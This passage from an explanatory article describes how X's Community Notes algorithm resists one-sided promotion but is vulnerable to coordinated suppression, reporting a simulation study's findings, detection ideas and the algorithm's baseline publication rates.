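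| | Average rating from group −1 | Average rating from group +1 | Helpfulness | Leaning | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.33 | −0.5 | No |
| Note 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | −0.1 | Yes |

If group −1 were ten times as large, Note 1 would have an average rating of 0.91, but the algorithm would still attribute much of that support to the note's leaning. A one-sided campaign to promote a note therefore has little effect.

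Suppressing a note is much easier. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. When about 20% of the raters voted down every helpful note with a particular leaning, the algorithm published none of those notes, while notes with the opposite leaning were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or chose notes by their leaning, as few as 5% of raters could suppress nearly all of the targeted notes.

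X also removes raters whose ratings match the algorithm's verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulation, this filter worked against small numbers of attackers who voted down all helpful notes. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they shifted the verdicts so far that the filter no longer removed them.

These percentages come from simulated people, and the attackers knew which notes were truly helpful. About 1.15 million people had rated notes on X by June 2025, so using 5% of them to suppress a whole category of notes would take nearly 58,000 accounts. A few dozen accounts might be able to stop a single note, since the average note had only about 71 ratings, but the simulation didn't test this.

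A sudden drop in published notes with one leaning could reveal a campaign. In the simulation, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to 1%. To detect such a drop, X would need a way to classify notes that doesn't rely on the algorithm, because the attack also makes the algorithm's estimates of their leaning less accurate.

In the simulation, the Community Notes algorithm failed to publish roughly 30% to 40% of helpful notes even when nobody was biased or hostile. X published only 8.3% of the notes submitted up to January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Truong and colleagues also cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it. Many notes get too few ratings. Others are correct but unwelcome to one side, and a rule that requires agreement will tend to hide those, however well supported they are.

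For dismissals, a platform could reverse the rule and require agreement from both sides before it demotes a source for everyone. Hostile accounts on one side could then not get a source demoted unless people on the other side rejected it too. In Community Notes, by contrast, one side can block a note by withholding its approval. The reversed rule would protect source A from a partisan campaign, but it would equally protect an inaccurate source with a loyal following on one side.
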